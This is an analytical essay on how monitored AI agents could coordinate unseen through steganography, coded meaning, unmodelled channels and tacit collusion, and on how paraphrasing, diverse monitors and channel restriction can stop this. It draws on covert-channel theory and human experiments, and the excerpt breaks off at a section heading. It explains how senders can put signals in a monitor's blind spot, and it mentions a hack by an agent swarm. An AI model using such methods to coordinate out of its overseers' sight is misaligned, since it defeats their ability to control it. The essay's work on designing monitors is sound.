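# How monitored AI agents might coordinate unseen, and what human evasion of censors shows about stopping them

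## Monitors, channels and coded meaning

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act. The agent plans a step towards a goal, takes it using the tools it has (such as a command line, a browser or a company's records), observes the result and repeats. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call a group of agents a multi-agent system if the agents can affect each other's actions or knowledge. The agents can have the same design. For example, an operator can start a thousand copies of one agent, each of which works from its own context, the text it has received and produced so far.

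Organisations that run such groups usually monitor them, mostly by reading the agents' messages, their commands and often their chain of thought, the reasoning text a language model writes before it acts or answers. This covers only the channels that somebody thought to list. Two agents could in principle coordinate through a channel nobody reads, or through words that somebody reads but misunderstands. Postal censors, operators of filtered websites, competition authorities and bridge tournament officials have dealt with this difficulty in people for much longer than anyone has worked with AI agents.

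### Why agents work in parallel, and who reads their messages

People usually run many agents at once because a large task can be divided among them. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents directed by one researcher had written in 11 days. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports a follow-up in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. The comparison is imperfect because the second team ran a newer model and started with 47 lemmas from the first proof.

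Those agents had to communicate. Early attempts at the September proof failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. In the follow-up, each agent worked in its own sandbox, a sealed computing environment without internet access. The thousand agents shared a code repository and a database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Cutting the agents off from each other would be the simplest protection against covert coordination, but here it would also have stopped the work.

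Groups on this scale are still unusual. Reid and colleagues, who consulted insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups in mid-2026, found that few organisations deliberately connect their agents. The main exceptions were coding tools that start several workers on parts of one job, and agents of different employees that encounter each other through shared documents, calendars or code. The tools for closer contact already exist, though. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent describes teams whose members message each other directly and share a task list. The company's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* lists five ways to organise a group, including a message bus and a shared store of findings. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) says that interaction among agents could plausibly come to exceed interaction that involves people.

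No staff of human readers could keep up with the messages that large groups of agents send. In a game experiment from Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), fifty agents sent about 5,900 messages in three hours, or roughly one every two seconds. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a hack that year in which a swarm of agents took part. Investigators from the research organisation METR faced about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up. They used AI for much of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000, and were left with some doubt about whether the AI had reported truthfully.

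Programs do most of the monitoring of AI agents, and people see what the programs pass on. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a layered system. The first layer is activation probes, which check a model's internal state instead of its text. Above them are a model that reviews the agent's work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and human responders. In Anthropic's thousand-agent run, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed all the actions afterwards.

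Some of this depends on the chain of thought remaining informative, which may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how much models can work out without writing their reasoning down, and how far they can control what they do write. Several ordinary ways of improving a model increased one of these abilities or the other. The researchers acknowledge that both are imperfect proxies, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor this way.

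### Two employees and a mailroom

Suppose that Ruth and Tom work at different branches of a company and write to each other through the company's post, and that their employer has a clerk open the letters. The employer is the *overseer*, the person or organisation responsible for what they do. The clerk is the *monitor*. A monitor inspects messages or actions for the overseer, and can be a person, a rule or a program.

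A *channel* is anything one party can vary and another can observe, whether or not anyone meant it for communication. The text of Ruth's letter is a channel, and so is the day she posts it, because she can choose the day and Tom can see the postmark. Computer security has used a similarly broad notion since 1973, when Butler Lampson published a note on stopping a program from leaking confidential data. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, retells Lampson's example. A customer gives private data to a service program, whose owner must not learn the data but receives a copy of the bill. The program can hide some of the data in the exact amount of the bill.

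An *unmodelled channel* is a way for the parties to communicate that the overseer has not accounted for. If the employer told the clerk to read the letters and nobody thought about postmarks, the day of posting is an unmodelled channel. Reading the letters more carefully will not help the clerk detect messages sent this way.

*Coded meaning* hides a message in ordinary words that have a second, privately agreed meaning. Ruth writes that her aunt is feeling better, and Tom remembers from a conversation last summer that this means the branch manager is away. The clerk reads every word but sees only news about an aunt. *Steganography* hides the existence of a message inside something that looks ordinary, as when Ruth writes between the lines in invisible ink. The two can overlap, but a monitor has to look for them differently, because a test for invisible ink won't reveal what "aunt" means to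 Tom. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with AI agents. It cites work by Guo and colleagues in which agents colluded through truthful, harmless-looking statements, and detectors built for steganography were useless against them.

*Tacit coordination* involves no messages. Ruth and Tom have never discussed overtime, but each can see from the staff rota that the other turns it down at short notice, and both keep turning it down. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) give a market example in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*. In simulations by Calvano and colleagues, pricing programs learned to hold prices above the competitive level without explicit communication, so a monitor would have had no messages to read.

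*Collusion* is coordination that the overseer forbids, or would forbid if it knew, whatever method the parties use. Ruth and Tom collude if they plan in plain English to pad their expenses. They probably don't if they use a private code to arrange a colleague's birthday party, unless the employer objects to codes as such. Idowu and colleagues list the boundary between harmful collusion and useful cooperation among the unsolved problems of policing AI agents. Monitors face this problem in practice too, because after cracking a code they still have to find out what it was for.

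### What covert coordination needs

Ruth and Tom need three things to coordinate without the clerk noticing: something that one can vary and the other can observe, a convention that both of them know and the clerk does not, and a reason to make the effort.

Schroeder de Witt, writing about security, arrives at a similar list. Engineers who cannot close a leak try to narrow it, assuming that less leaked information means less harm. He argues that this assumption is safe only if at least one of three conditions holds: the sender is not strategic and so does not try to leak the most damaging information, the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on which fact matters, or the leak is too narrow to carry even that fact. These are conditions on harm, so they closely but not exactly match what Ruth and Tom need. The argument is conceptual and is not backed by an experiment.

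A very small channel can be enough to pass on a damaging fact, because some of these facts are answers to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a person is likely to default on a loan. People can also share a convention without having met to agree on it. They can rely on what game theorists call a Schelling point, an option that stands out to several people who cannot confer and that each expects the others to notice too. If the same reading of the aunt's health would seem obvious to both Ruth and Tom, they would not have needed last summer's conversation.

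An overseer can attack each need separately. The employer could replace letters with a printed card, which leaves little to vary. It could hire a clerk who knows that Ruth's aunt died years ago, which would make the convention useless. Or it could weaken the pair's reason to coordinate, by punishing them or by rewarding whichever of them confesses. Competition authorities rely heavily on that last approach. Idowu and colleagues recount how the truck maker MAN revealed a price cartel to the European Commission and so escaped a fine of about €1.2 billion, while the other members paid. They also cite simulations by Chica and colleagues in which a large enough penalty for pricing above the market average brought collusion among pricing programs close to zero. In that case the overseer could see the forbidden outcome directly in the price, but an overseer that can't see the outcome has nothing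 to penalize.

### Three monitor designs

*Paraphrasing* means rewording each message before delivery while keeping its meaning. The clerk retypes Ruth's letter in the clerk's own words. Ruth can still vary her phrasing, but Tom never sees the phrases she chose. A signal in the content still gets through, because a faithful paraphrase will report that the aunt is feeling better.

*Diverse monitors* are several monitors that differ in knowledge, method or origin and inspect the same traffic. Among clerks who censor letters, for example, one might know the family while another tallies postmarks. Diverse monitors target the convention, which works only as long as no monitor shares it or can infer it. Where penalties follow detection, a higher chance of being caught also weakens the reason to send hidden messages. The approach depends on real differences between the monitors, since five clerks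 with the same training will tend to miss the same letters.

*Channel restriction* removes or narrows the choices through which a signal could pass, such as free text, free numbers or shared storage. It also limits what can be varied to carry a signal, but does so at the sender's end. For example, the employer issues the printed card and posts it every Friday. In Lampson's example, the customer could write the bill, so that the owner could only accept or reject it. Schroeder de Witt reports that when a channel has to stay open, Lampson advised reducing its capacity as far as the system's usefulness permits.

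None of the three designs does much about Ruth and Tom's reason for coordinating. They want to coordinate as much as they did before, and may try something else if they can't use the letters.

### When a design has held up

Five measures matter in judging a design, and a good score on one can hide a bad score on another.

- Share of signals caught. A signal counts as caught when it reaches someone who can act on it. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but not how many of the flagged transcripts survive the later filters and reach a human reviewer.
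- Delay before detection. A clerk who works out the code a month later has learned something about Ruth and Tom but has not stopped them. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents worked after the fact, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that a faster version might eventually check actions before agents take them.
- Whether the intended reader still understood. Paraphrasing can destroy a signal that no one ever noticed. A count of catches would give it no credit for that.
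- Harm to innocent messages. A clerk who burns all the post stops every code in it. Idowu and colleagues warn of a milder version, in which heavy penalties make agents so cautious that they give up legitimate cooperation.
- Displacement, the movement of signalling to another channel after one has closed. If Ruth turns to postmarks once the clerk starts retyping her letters, the retyping will look like a success to anyone who examines only the letters.

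### Successes that nobody recorded

The evidence on these measures includes mathematical results on what a monitor can and cannot prevent, laboratory studies in which volunteers invent codes, and records of people evading real monitors. The records cover users of filtered social media, wartime letter writers, bidders in auctions, airlines setting fares, and partners in bridge games. The evidence on AI agents comes from controlled experiments, mostly recent, and a few incidents from 2026.

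The historical records have a serious weakness because they omit evasion that went undetected. Suppose the clerk's file holds 40 coded letters. The clerk caught 80% of them if ten others got through, but only 4% if 960 did, and the file would look the same either way. The file probably also makes evaders seem less skilled than they were, because clumsy codes are easier to catch than good ones. Confessions and memoirs fill some of the gap, but only for people who chose to talk.

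Monitors of AI agents have the same problem. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of coding sessions over five months. It raised no highest-severity alerts and about 1,000 moderate ones, many of which came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. It also flagged every case that employees had reported independently. GovAI objects that outsiders can learn little from this if employees notice only the obvious cases, which seems right.

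GovAI proposes that companies report how many simulated attacks reach human review. This supplies the missing total, because testers know how many attacks they planted. But they can plant only the kinds of signal they have thought of, so a channel that the monitor misses because nobody thought of it is likely to be missing from the test too.

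## What theory says a monitor can and cannot prevent

Half a century ago, computer scientists were already facing the problem of channels that nobody had thought of. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) called the task of keeping a program from leaking its customer's data the "confinement problem". He noted that leaks are harder to notice than bad work. Bad work leaves wrong results, which the customer can show when asking for compensation, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

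### Lampson's list of leaks

Lampson gave other examples besides the doctored bill. A program can write the data to a file for the program's owner to collect, or use a file without writing anything in it. If the system lets only one program open a file at a time, one program can signal yes or no by opening the file or leaving it closed, and a second can read the signal by trying to open it. A program can also signal by working harder, which slows the whole machine down. That channel is noisy and may be very slow, but Lampson pointed out that information theory allows reliable communication through it as long as the effect is not zero.

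The customer could stop all of these leaks by forbidding the program to keep any memory between jobs or to call any other program. Lampson thought this quite impractical, since it would rule out even routine requests to the operating system. He proposed instead to list every channel and let the customer decide what goes into each. To control the machine's speed, for example, the operating system might slow the program down or generate pointless disk activity until the load matched the customer's specification.

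Blocking a known channel in this way is conceptually simple, though it can take a lot of resources. But Lampson's guarantee depends on a list of channels that nobody can show to be complete. He doubted that there was any rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system, and he treated his own examples as a full list only for the sake of argument.

### Two prisoners and a warden

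In 1983 Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories posed a similar problem about people. Two accomplices in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden will let them exchange letters only if he can read everything in them. The prisoners accept and look for a way to communicate secretly through the letters he reads. The warden allows the letters because he hopes to slip in a forged one. The prisoners expect this and insist on being able to check that each letter is genuine.

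The puzzle came from arms control. Anderson (1996), in *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, says the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. A sensor might report how many missiles there were, but must not reveal where. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains how the two sides' demands left room for a hidden message. The country that owns the sensor needs proof that a reading is genuine, and the host country needs to check that the reading contains nothing else. Suppose every reading has two valid encrypted forms, and the host's key decrypts both to the same reading. The host finds nothing wrong, but the owner can tell which form the sensor sent, and so receives one extra bit, a yes or a no. Simmons also showed that two digital signature schemes of the time left enough spare choice to carry a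 hidden message as long as the open one. An outside mathematician soon broke one of the schemes, the most practical example, but the principle still held.

Overseers sometimes test AI agents for covert coordination by posing as a collaborator and seeing whether an agent responds. Schroeder de Witt argues that this test stops working once agents can authenticate each other's messages, as the prisoners insist on doing with their letters, even though authentication improves security in other ways.

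Anderson distinguishes between a passive warden, who reads the letters and raises the alarm if he finds something, and an active warden, who alters them to destroy anything hidden. An active warden can close a channel completely by replacing the hidden part with noise, but only if he understands the correspondence at least as well as the prisoners do and the hidden part separates cleanly from the open part. Often the two parts do not separate cleanly. If a prisoner can add a little noise to a picture without spoiling it, the warden can add the same amount, but he does not know which parts of the picture matter, so he can only reduce how much hidden information gets through.

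### How easily a reader can detect a hidden message

A passive warden has to tell letters with a hidden message from letters without one. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed measuring the difficulty of this by relative entropy, which expresses how far apart two probability distributions are. Let P(x) be the probability that ordinary correspondence produces the letter x, and Q(x) the probability that correspondence with hidden messages produces it. Then

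D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible letters. If D is zero, the two kinds of correspondence are statistically identical, and no test that looks only at the letters can beat guessing. The larger D is, the better a warden can do in principle.

Suppose that Ruth normally mentions her aunt in 10% of her letters, but in 30% of them while she and Tom are using their code, and that nothing else about the letters changes. D is then about 0.17 bits per letter, so the clerk learns almost nothing from a single letter. If the letters are independent of each other, D adds up to about 5 bits over 30 letters. A clerk who accuses anyone who mentions an aunt in at least eight of 30 letters would catch 72% of code users and wrongly accuse fewer than 1% of innocent writers. But if Ruth mentions her aunt as often as she always did, and in no unusual pattern, D is zero and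 the clerk can't detect the code however many letters he or she reads.

More traffic usually helps the monitor, as long as the hiding is imperfect. Ker, Filler and Fridrich found that the amount a sender can safely hide grows only about as fast as the square root of the traffic, which they call the square root law. A hundred times as many letters therefore allow about ten times as much hidden content. Li and Craver (2011), in *A square-root law for active wardens*, found a separate limit for senders and receivers who share no secret key. The number of errors an active warden must introduce to wreck their message also grows no faster than the square root of the length of the text that hides it. Spreading a message over more text therefore makes it more fragile, because the warden needs to corrupt a smaller share of the text.

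The clerk's calculation depended on knowing how often Ruth mentions her aunt when she has nothing to hide. In practice, the monitor doesn't have a correct P, so the outcome depends on whether the monitor or the prisoners have the better model of ordinary letters. Anderson thought that wardens can do their job only because nobody can model ordinary correspondence perfectly. With a perfect model, the prisoners could turn any secret into a letter that looks ordinary in every respect, and the warden would have to let it pass.

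Language models model ordinary text very well. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, notes that they have made undetectable steganography practical, although every such scheme needs some resource that only the two parties share. He concludes that evidence of a secure code has to come from somewhere other than the messages. For instance, an overseer can check whether the suspected partner reacts to the exact wording of a message while an uninvolved agent in the same position does not. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) similarly measures how much more useful a message is to a reader who knows the code than to one who doesn't. Neither approach requires the overseer to define what ordinary traffic looks like, but experiments are needed to show whether they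 work on real agents.

### How much a free choice can carry

Simmons's sensor could choose between two forms, so it could hide one bit. In general, a choice among n equally acceptable options carries up to log₂(n) bits, because that is how many yes-or-no answers it takes to single out one option. For example, a choice among eight options can carry three bits.

Small choices add up quickly. Suppose a letter has ten places where Ruth can choose among eight synonyms. She can write the letter in 8¹⁰ ways, or slightly over a billion, so her choice can carry 10 × log₂(8) = 30 bits, enough for any nine-digit number. The clerk sees a normal letter whichever version Ruth picks.

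The figure is a maximum that assumes all eight synonyms are equally natural. If Ruth ordinarily uses one of them half of the time and divides the rest evenly among the other seven, she has to keep to those proportions to avoid standing out, and the ten choices then carry at most about 24 bits. The calculation also assumes that Tom knows the convention and reads every word correctly. It does not show whether two people, or two AI agents, could devise and keep to such a convention without first arranging it openly.

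### What rewording removes

A clerk who retypes every letter in his own words is an active warden. According to the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, rewriting or otherwise processing a message without access to a secret cannot add information about that secret to the message.

Call the secret B, and divide Ruth's letter into its meaning M and its wording W. The information that the letter carries about the secret then splits into two parts:

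I(B; M, W) = I(B; M) + I(B; W | M).

The first term on the right is what Tom could learn from the meaning alone, and the second is what the wording adds for someone who already knows the meaning. Denamganaï defines an ideal paraphraser as one that preserves the meaning, never sees the secret, and produces a new text that depends on the old one only through its meaning. If Y is the text that reaches Tom, the inequality gives

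I(B; Y) ≤ I(B; M).

Once the clerk has reworded the letter, its wording no longer carries any secret information. In the synonym example, the hidden information falls from 30 bits to zero, and the clerk did not need to break the code or even know there was one. A monitor who only reads the letter cannot do this. If the employer dictated the letter's content, so that its meaning has nothing to do with the secret, the reworded letter carries no secret information at all.

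But if Ruth chooses what to write about, her choice survives paraphrasing. If she has 16 true and equally ordinary pieces of news and reports one of them, her choice can carry four bits, and a perfect paraphrase preserves all four. A more faithful paraphrase does not help, because it preserves the choice more reliably. Anderson gives the example of a mapmaker who draws a small map from a more detailed one and must decide which features to leave out. Many of those decisions are arbitrary, and a colleague who redraws the finished map will copy them. AI agents make similar decisions all the time when they summarise documents or report on their progress.

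Real paraphrasers also fall short of the definition. One that leaves each of the ten words alone with a probability of 10%, and otherwise picks one of the eight synonyms at random, would cut the capacity from 30 bits per letter to about 0.43. Several letters with suitable repetition could still carry a reliable yes or no. Only measurements can show how close an actual rewriter comes to the ideal, and whether its errors are as random as the ones in this example.

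How well a monitor can remove hidden messages depends largely on how clearly anyone can specify what the visible message means. Fisk and colleagues (2002), in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*, built an active warden into a network firewall. They defined "minimal requisite fidelity" as a degree of accuracy that users can accept and that still destroys covert communication. For images, this depends on what people can perceive, which nobody can specify exactly. Internet protocols have written specifications that define each field's purpose, so a warden can rewrite whatever the specification leaves open without breaking the connection. The researchers had high assurance that this eliminates certain channels completely. An AI agent's database requests resemble these protocols, but its written progress notes are closer to images because their meaning is harder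 to specify.

A stricter clerk could convert each letter to a standard form and send only that. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) proves that the private information in the converted message cannot exceed the freedom that remains once the task has fixed the content. Suppose there are 1,024 possible standard messages, and the one sent differs from the one the task requires in 1% of cases. The bound is then about 0.18 bits per message, and with no deviations it is zero. An overseer could estimate the 1% from a sample, but the paper cautions that using that estimate in the formula guarantees nothing about messages outside the sample. The bound also assumes that somebody can state what the task requires, which may be the hardest part in open-ended work, where agents are most useful.

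### Several monitors with the same blind spot

Adding monitors can catch signals that one clerk misses. If three clerks each miss 20% of signals, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. Clerks with the same training probably miss some of the same signals, so more than 0.8% would get past them.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let c be the share of signals that no monitor can see, and let q be the share of the remaining signals that each monitor misses independently. The share that k monitors all miss is then

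c + (1 − c) · qᵏ.

If each clerk still misses 20% of signals, but half of those misses are common to all three, then c, the share of signals they all miss for the same reason, is 10%, and q, each clerk's miss rate on the rest, is about 11%. Together the three clerks miss 10.1% of signals, over twelve times as much as if their misses were independent. Hiring more clerks with the same blind spot hardly helps, since even a hundred would miss 10%. Halving c while keeping each clerk's miss rate at 20% would reduce the three clerks' combined miss rate to about 5.4%.

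Additional monitors raise more false alarms even when they catch little that the others miss. If three clerks each wrongly flag 1% of innocent letters, their errors are independent, and one flag is enough to stop a letter, together they will stop about 3% of innocent letters.

The model assumes that signals fall into the blind spot by chance. A sender who knows where the blind spot is can put every signal there, and the monitors will miss them all, however well they score on average in tests. An unmodelled channel is this kind of blind spot, because no monitor checks it. Researchers cannot estimate c from the monitors' own records, so they have to plant signals and measure how often real monitors miss the same ones.

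### How much leakage the old standards tolerated

Channel restriction gives a sender fewer options, which means a smaller n in the capacity formula. A printed card with five boxes to tick still allows 32 combinations, or five bits, if Ruth can tick them as she likes. If an auctioneer lets bidders name any amount, they can use the last digits to signal. Removing all such freedom tends to make a system useless, so computer security experts have long asked how much leakage is tolerable.

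In *A Guideline on Covert Channels* (1985), the US Department of Defense classed a leak of more than 100 bits per second as high, because many computer terminals of the day ran at about that speed. It accepted leaks below one bit per second in most settings, but called for the ability to audit any that might exceed one bit every ten seconds. It tolerated these leaks because reducing them further often slows the system for legitimate users.

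Some restrictions on hidden communication add little overhead. A 1993 guide in the US government series known as *The Rainbow Books* describes a channel that arises when a system numbers its running programs in sequence. A program can signal by starting another program or not, and an observer can tell which it did by whether a number has been skipped. Such channels could carry 10 to 500 bits per second, and assigning the numbers at random reduces this to almost nothing with negligible overhead. Blurring the clock that programs see, so that they can't time each other precisely, slowed one system by 5–6%. Auditing is harder because users can encrypt what they leak, so an auditor generally can't recover the content or even distinguish a leak from noise.

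The same guide says that the 1985 limits were not based on any particular policy, and gives two examples to show that no single limit would suit every system. One system stores up to 10,000 satellite images of crops and leaks 10,000 bits per second. Leaking an image takes about 200 seconds at that rate, so an hour of leaking, which an audit would very likely notice, exposes less than 0.2% of the collection. Another system leaks only 0.1 bits per second but handles 64-bit encryption keys that remain in use for about eight hours. Leaking a key takes under 11 minutes. The guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system, so that leaking a key takes longer than the key stays in use.

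Moskowitz and Kang concluded in *Covert Channels* that capacity alone does not measure how dangerous a channel is. They added a "small message criterion" because a short message can matter a great deal even when the long-run rate is low. Schroeder de Witt worries about damaging yes-or-no facts, and a channel carrying only 0.002 bits per second would leak one in about eight minutes. He accepts that reducing capacity works when the harm is spread over a large record, as with the crop images, but argues that the overseer has to remove the channel entirely when the harm depends on a single fact.

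Current US guidance no longer sets a numerical limit on the bandwidth of covert channels. *SC-31*, a security control published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks organisations to look for these channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. An optional extension has them reduce it to a value they choose. None of NIST's standard sets of controls includes SC-31, even the one for high-risk systems. The estimate would be difficult for AI agents anyway. Engineers in the 1980s could time each operation and calculate a channel's capacity, but nobody has a comparable specification for everything a language model can vary.

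### Coordination without a message

Even if an overseer removes every channel, Ruth and Tom may still be able to act together by relying on a Schelling point, or focal point, an idea the economist Thomas Schelling set out in 1960.

Suppose two employees want to call in sick on the same day out of ten but cannot confer. If each picks at random, they match 10% of the time. But if one of the days is the annual stocktaking, which everyone dislikes, each might pick it with a probability of 70% and otherwise choose evenly among the rest. They would then match 50% of the time, without sending any message that a clerk could intercept, paraphrase or block. A public event can also coordinate them, for example if both read the same headline and take it as a cue.

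Focal points can lead two people to the same choice, but they can't give Tom information that only Ruth has. If Tom doesn't know that the branch manager is away, Ruth needs a channel to tell him. Closing channels therefore does a good deal for an overseer who mainly fears leaks of private data, but less for one who fears joint action. The theory also doesn't predict which option will stand out to a particular pair, so that has to be tested in the laboratory. Results for people may not hold for two copies of the same language model, because the same options may stand out to both.

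Repetition gives a second route. Consider two agents that sell the same product every day. Each earns €10 a day if both keep the price high, and €5 if both keep it low. If only one cuts its price, it earns €15 that day and its rival earns nothing. On a single day, cutting the price always pays. But suppose that each keeps its price high until the other cuts, and charges the low price for ever afterwards. Cutting then brings €5 extra today and costs €5 on every later day. Let δ be the value today of a euro earned tomorrow, including the chance that there will be no tomorrow. Keeping the price high is worthwhile if

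10 / (1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 5δ / (1 − δ),

which works out to δ ≥ 0.5. Sellers that care enough about the future can sustain the high price without a word to each other.

This argument holds only if each seller can observe the other's past prices, so the price is, strictly speaking, a channel, though a market can hardly do without it. It also holds only if the sellers don't both know in advance which day is the last. If they did, both would cut the price that day, which would remove the reason to keep it high the day before, and so on back to the start. Even when the high price is stable, the low one is too, and usually many arrangements in between are as well. The mathematics doesn't determine which one a pair of agents will reach, or how long they will take.

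Denamganaï accepts that his test, like a monitor that reads messages, has nothing to detect when agents collude through shared incentives and keep their messages neutral. The overseer can then only change the incentives, or what the agents can observe and expect of each other. Schroeder de Witt thinks such changes may be more effective than closer monitoring. He concedes that tools for controlling access are well developed, but that it is far from clear what tools could control common knowledge.

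## Laboratory experiments on how people build a code

Information theory gives the number of bits a free choice can carry, but two people can use those bits only if they share a convention. Ruth and Tom agreed on theirs in a conversation last summer. Psychologists have tested whether strangers can develop a convention without such a conversation by pairing them in computer games that are hard to win without communicating, and giving them no language to use. Economists have run related experiments in which volunteers play competing sellers and the experimenter decides how much the sellers can tell each other.

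### A pad that cannot write

Galantucci (2005), in *An Experimental Study of the Emergence of Human Communication Systems*, had ten pairs of players move two figures through a four-room building. Each player controlled one figure and saw only the room it was in. A pair won a round if both figures ended up in the same room after at most one move each. Players who did not communicate could expect to win half the rounds, and at that rate they would lose points quickly.

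The partners sat in different places, and neither knew who the other was. They could communicate only by drawing on a pad with a stylus. The pad transmitted the hand's sideways movements, but the trace drifted steadily downwards whatever the hand did, and soon faded. This made letters, numerals and most drawings useless.

Nine of the ten pairs reached the target score within three hours, after 76 minutes on average, though one of them needed repeated prompting from the experimenter. Four pairs stopped playing early on to walk their figures through the rooms together and agree on a mark for each room, which Galantucci calls a naming tour. They took about half an hour on average. The other five successful pairs learned the marks by trial and error during play, for example by copying a mark and watching where the partner went, and averaged nearly two hours. In the pair that failed, one player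 used the same mark for "I am here" and "I am going there", and ignored the partner's attempts to sort this out.

An overseer would learn most by watching a naming tour, when the partners openly connect each mark to its meaning, and could learn much less from the marks afterwards. Cracking one pair's code would also have given an overseer only limited help with another's, because the pairs often built different systems. Three pairs numbered the rooms, four based their marks on the icon on each room's floor, and two drew a line on the left or right of the pad to show which side of the map they were on. Even two pairs that had developed nearly the same system extended it in quite different ways when they moved on to larger games.

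The left-right code did not distinguish the upper rooms from the lower ones. The players told them apart using what they knew of the map and their own position, so a monitor who saw only the marks would have lacked part of the message.

Galantucci also had pairs play with the pads off. In the four-room game, eight pairs averaged 22.5 points in five minutes with the pads and lost an average of 16.5 without them. In a nine-room game, where partners had to find a prey and catch it together, the same pairs averaged 20.75 points with the pads and still gained 6.75 without them. Most had developed silent habits, such as dividing the rooms between them during the search. One pair agreed on marks for only four of the nine rooms but had such good habits that it finished in 14 minutes, while another agreed on seven marks and took 45 minutes. Partners can therefore keep some of what they learned while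 working together after a channel is closed, although in the simpler game they lost nearly all of it.

### Noticing that something is a signal

Galantucci's players knew that the pad was for communication. In an unmodelled channel, the receiver first has to notice that behaviour with an ordinary purpose also carries a message. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009) designed a game around this problem in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*. Each player moved a stick figure around a box of four squares. The computer coloured each square red, blue, green or yellow at random. Players could see both figures move, but they could see only the colours in their own box. A pair scored a point if both players finished on the same colour, and its result was its longest unbroken run of points. Players could communicate only through the same movements that took their figures to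 a square.

Seven of the 12 pairs managed to communicate within the time limit of 43 minutes, or about 200 rounds. Their best runs ranged from 14 to 83 points, while none of the other five pairs got beyond seven.

Five of the seven successful pairs developed their code in much the same way. They first settled on a default colour, usually red, and went to it whenever they could. This involved no communication, but each player came to expect the other to do it. A player who had no red square would then do something odd, such as going back and forth or circling the box. The partner noticed, and took it to mean something like "no red". Over further rounds the odd movement came to stand for a particular second colour, and the pair then easily added the others. In the remaining two pairs, one player invented a complete system and kept using it until the partner understood it.

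In a second version of the game, the computer withheld a colour from the next round whenever a pair scored on it. The players did not know this. A finished code would have worked as well as before, but a default colour could no longer win twice in a row. Only two of 12 new pairs managed to communicate. The researchers calculated a 3.5% probability that so large a difference between the two versions would arise by chance, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small samples, gives about 9%. The average score also fell, which makes a real effect more likely.

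The researchers found another sign that shared routines matter. In 17 of the 24 pairs, at least one player tried to signal with a conspicuous movement. The partner recognised the signal in all six of these pairs that had a default colour, but in only three of the 11 that did not. Pairs were not randomly assigned to have a default colour, so good players may simply be better at both settling on one and recognising signals. Still, the two results together suggest that an overseer could make it harder for parties to invent a code by disrupting their routines, for instance by changing the order or format of their tasks. This would do little against a code the parties already shared before they started.

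Movements that stand out to a partner may also stand out to a monitor. In a student thesis, Blom trained a neural network to infer from players' movements which colour they were signalling, using data from 23 pairs in the same game. The network was more accurate for pairs that had established communication than for those that hadn't, and its accuracy had a strong positive correlation with the share of rounds a pair won. But it had only a few possible meanings to consider, and the players had no reason to disguise their signals.

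Galantucci et al. (2012) cite both games as cases in which people created communication systems in media nobody had used for communication before. It is harder to say how often real evaders would succeed. Galantucci recruited players with flyers at a university library and paid them $10 an hour. Scott-Phillips and colleagues used a student employment website and paid £6, plus £20 to each member of the best pair. People who have more at stake and already know each other might do better than these strangers, but the strangers had nobody trying to stop them.

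### Matching without a signal

Pairs that used a default colour had to settle on the same one without discussion. Of the six that did, three chose red, two blue, one green and none yellow. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, had earlier tested this kind of agreement directly. They asked people to name any flower, year, colour or positive number. Some just picked an answer, and others tried to give the same answer as someone else. Geurts (2015) reproduces the most common answers in lecture slides, from which one can calculate how often two randomly chosen people would agree.

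| Question | Top answer when picking freely | Top answer when trying to match | Agreement when picking freely | Agreement when trying to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Rose (35%) | Rose (67%) | 16% | 47% |
| Year | 1971 (8%) | 1990 (61%) | 2% | 39% |
| Colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) | 27% | 42% |
| Positive number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) | 3% | 21% |

The agreement rates count only the most common answers. Including the rest would add at most about four percentage points to any of them.

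Agreement rose most, proportionally, for years and numbers, which offer so many options that two people picking at random would almost never agree. People also gave up their own preferences to match. Blue was the favourite colour, but most people trying to match chose red. Most of them chose 1990 as the year, presumably because it was the current one.

Even so, two people trying to name the same flower would fail slightly more often than they succeeded. A focal point is therefore a poor basis for a joint action that has to work the first time. It is more useful to a pair that can try repeatedly and see the results, as the players of the colour game could. A monitor from the same culture can also guess that people will say "rose" or "1", so a focal point is less private than a convention based on a remembered conversation.

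According to *Focal Points and Payoff Information*, labels such as these are very effective when every way of matching is equally good for everyone, but they can fail when the parties prefer different outcomes. In some two-option games run by Crawford and colleagues in 2008, a difference of as little as 2% in the players' payoffs made them match less often than they would have by choosing at random.

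### Sellers who could chat, announce prices or only watch

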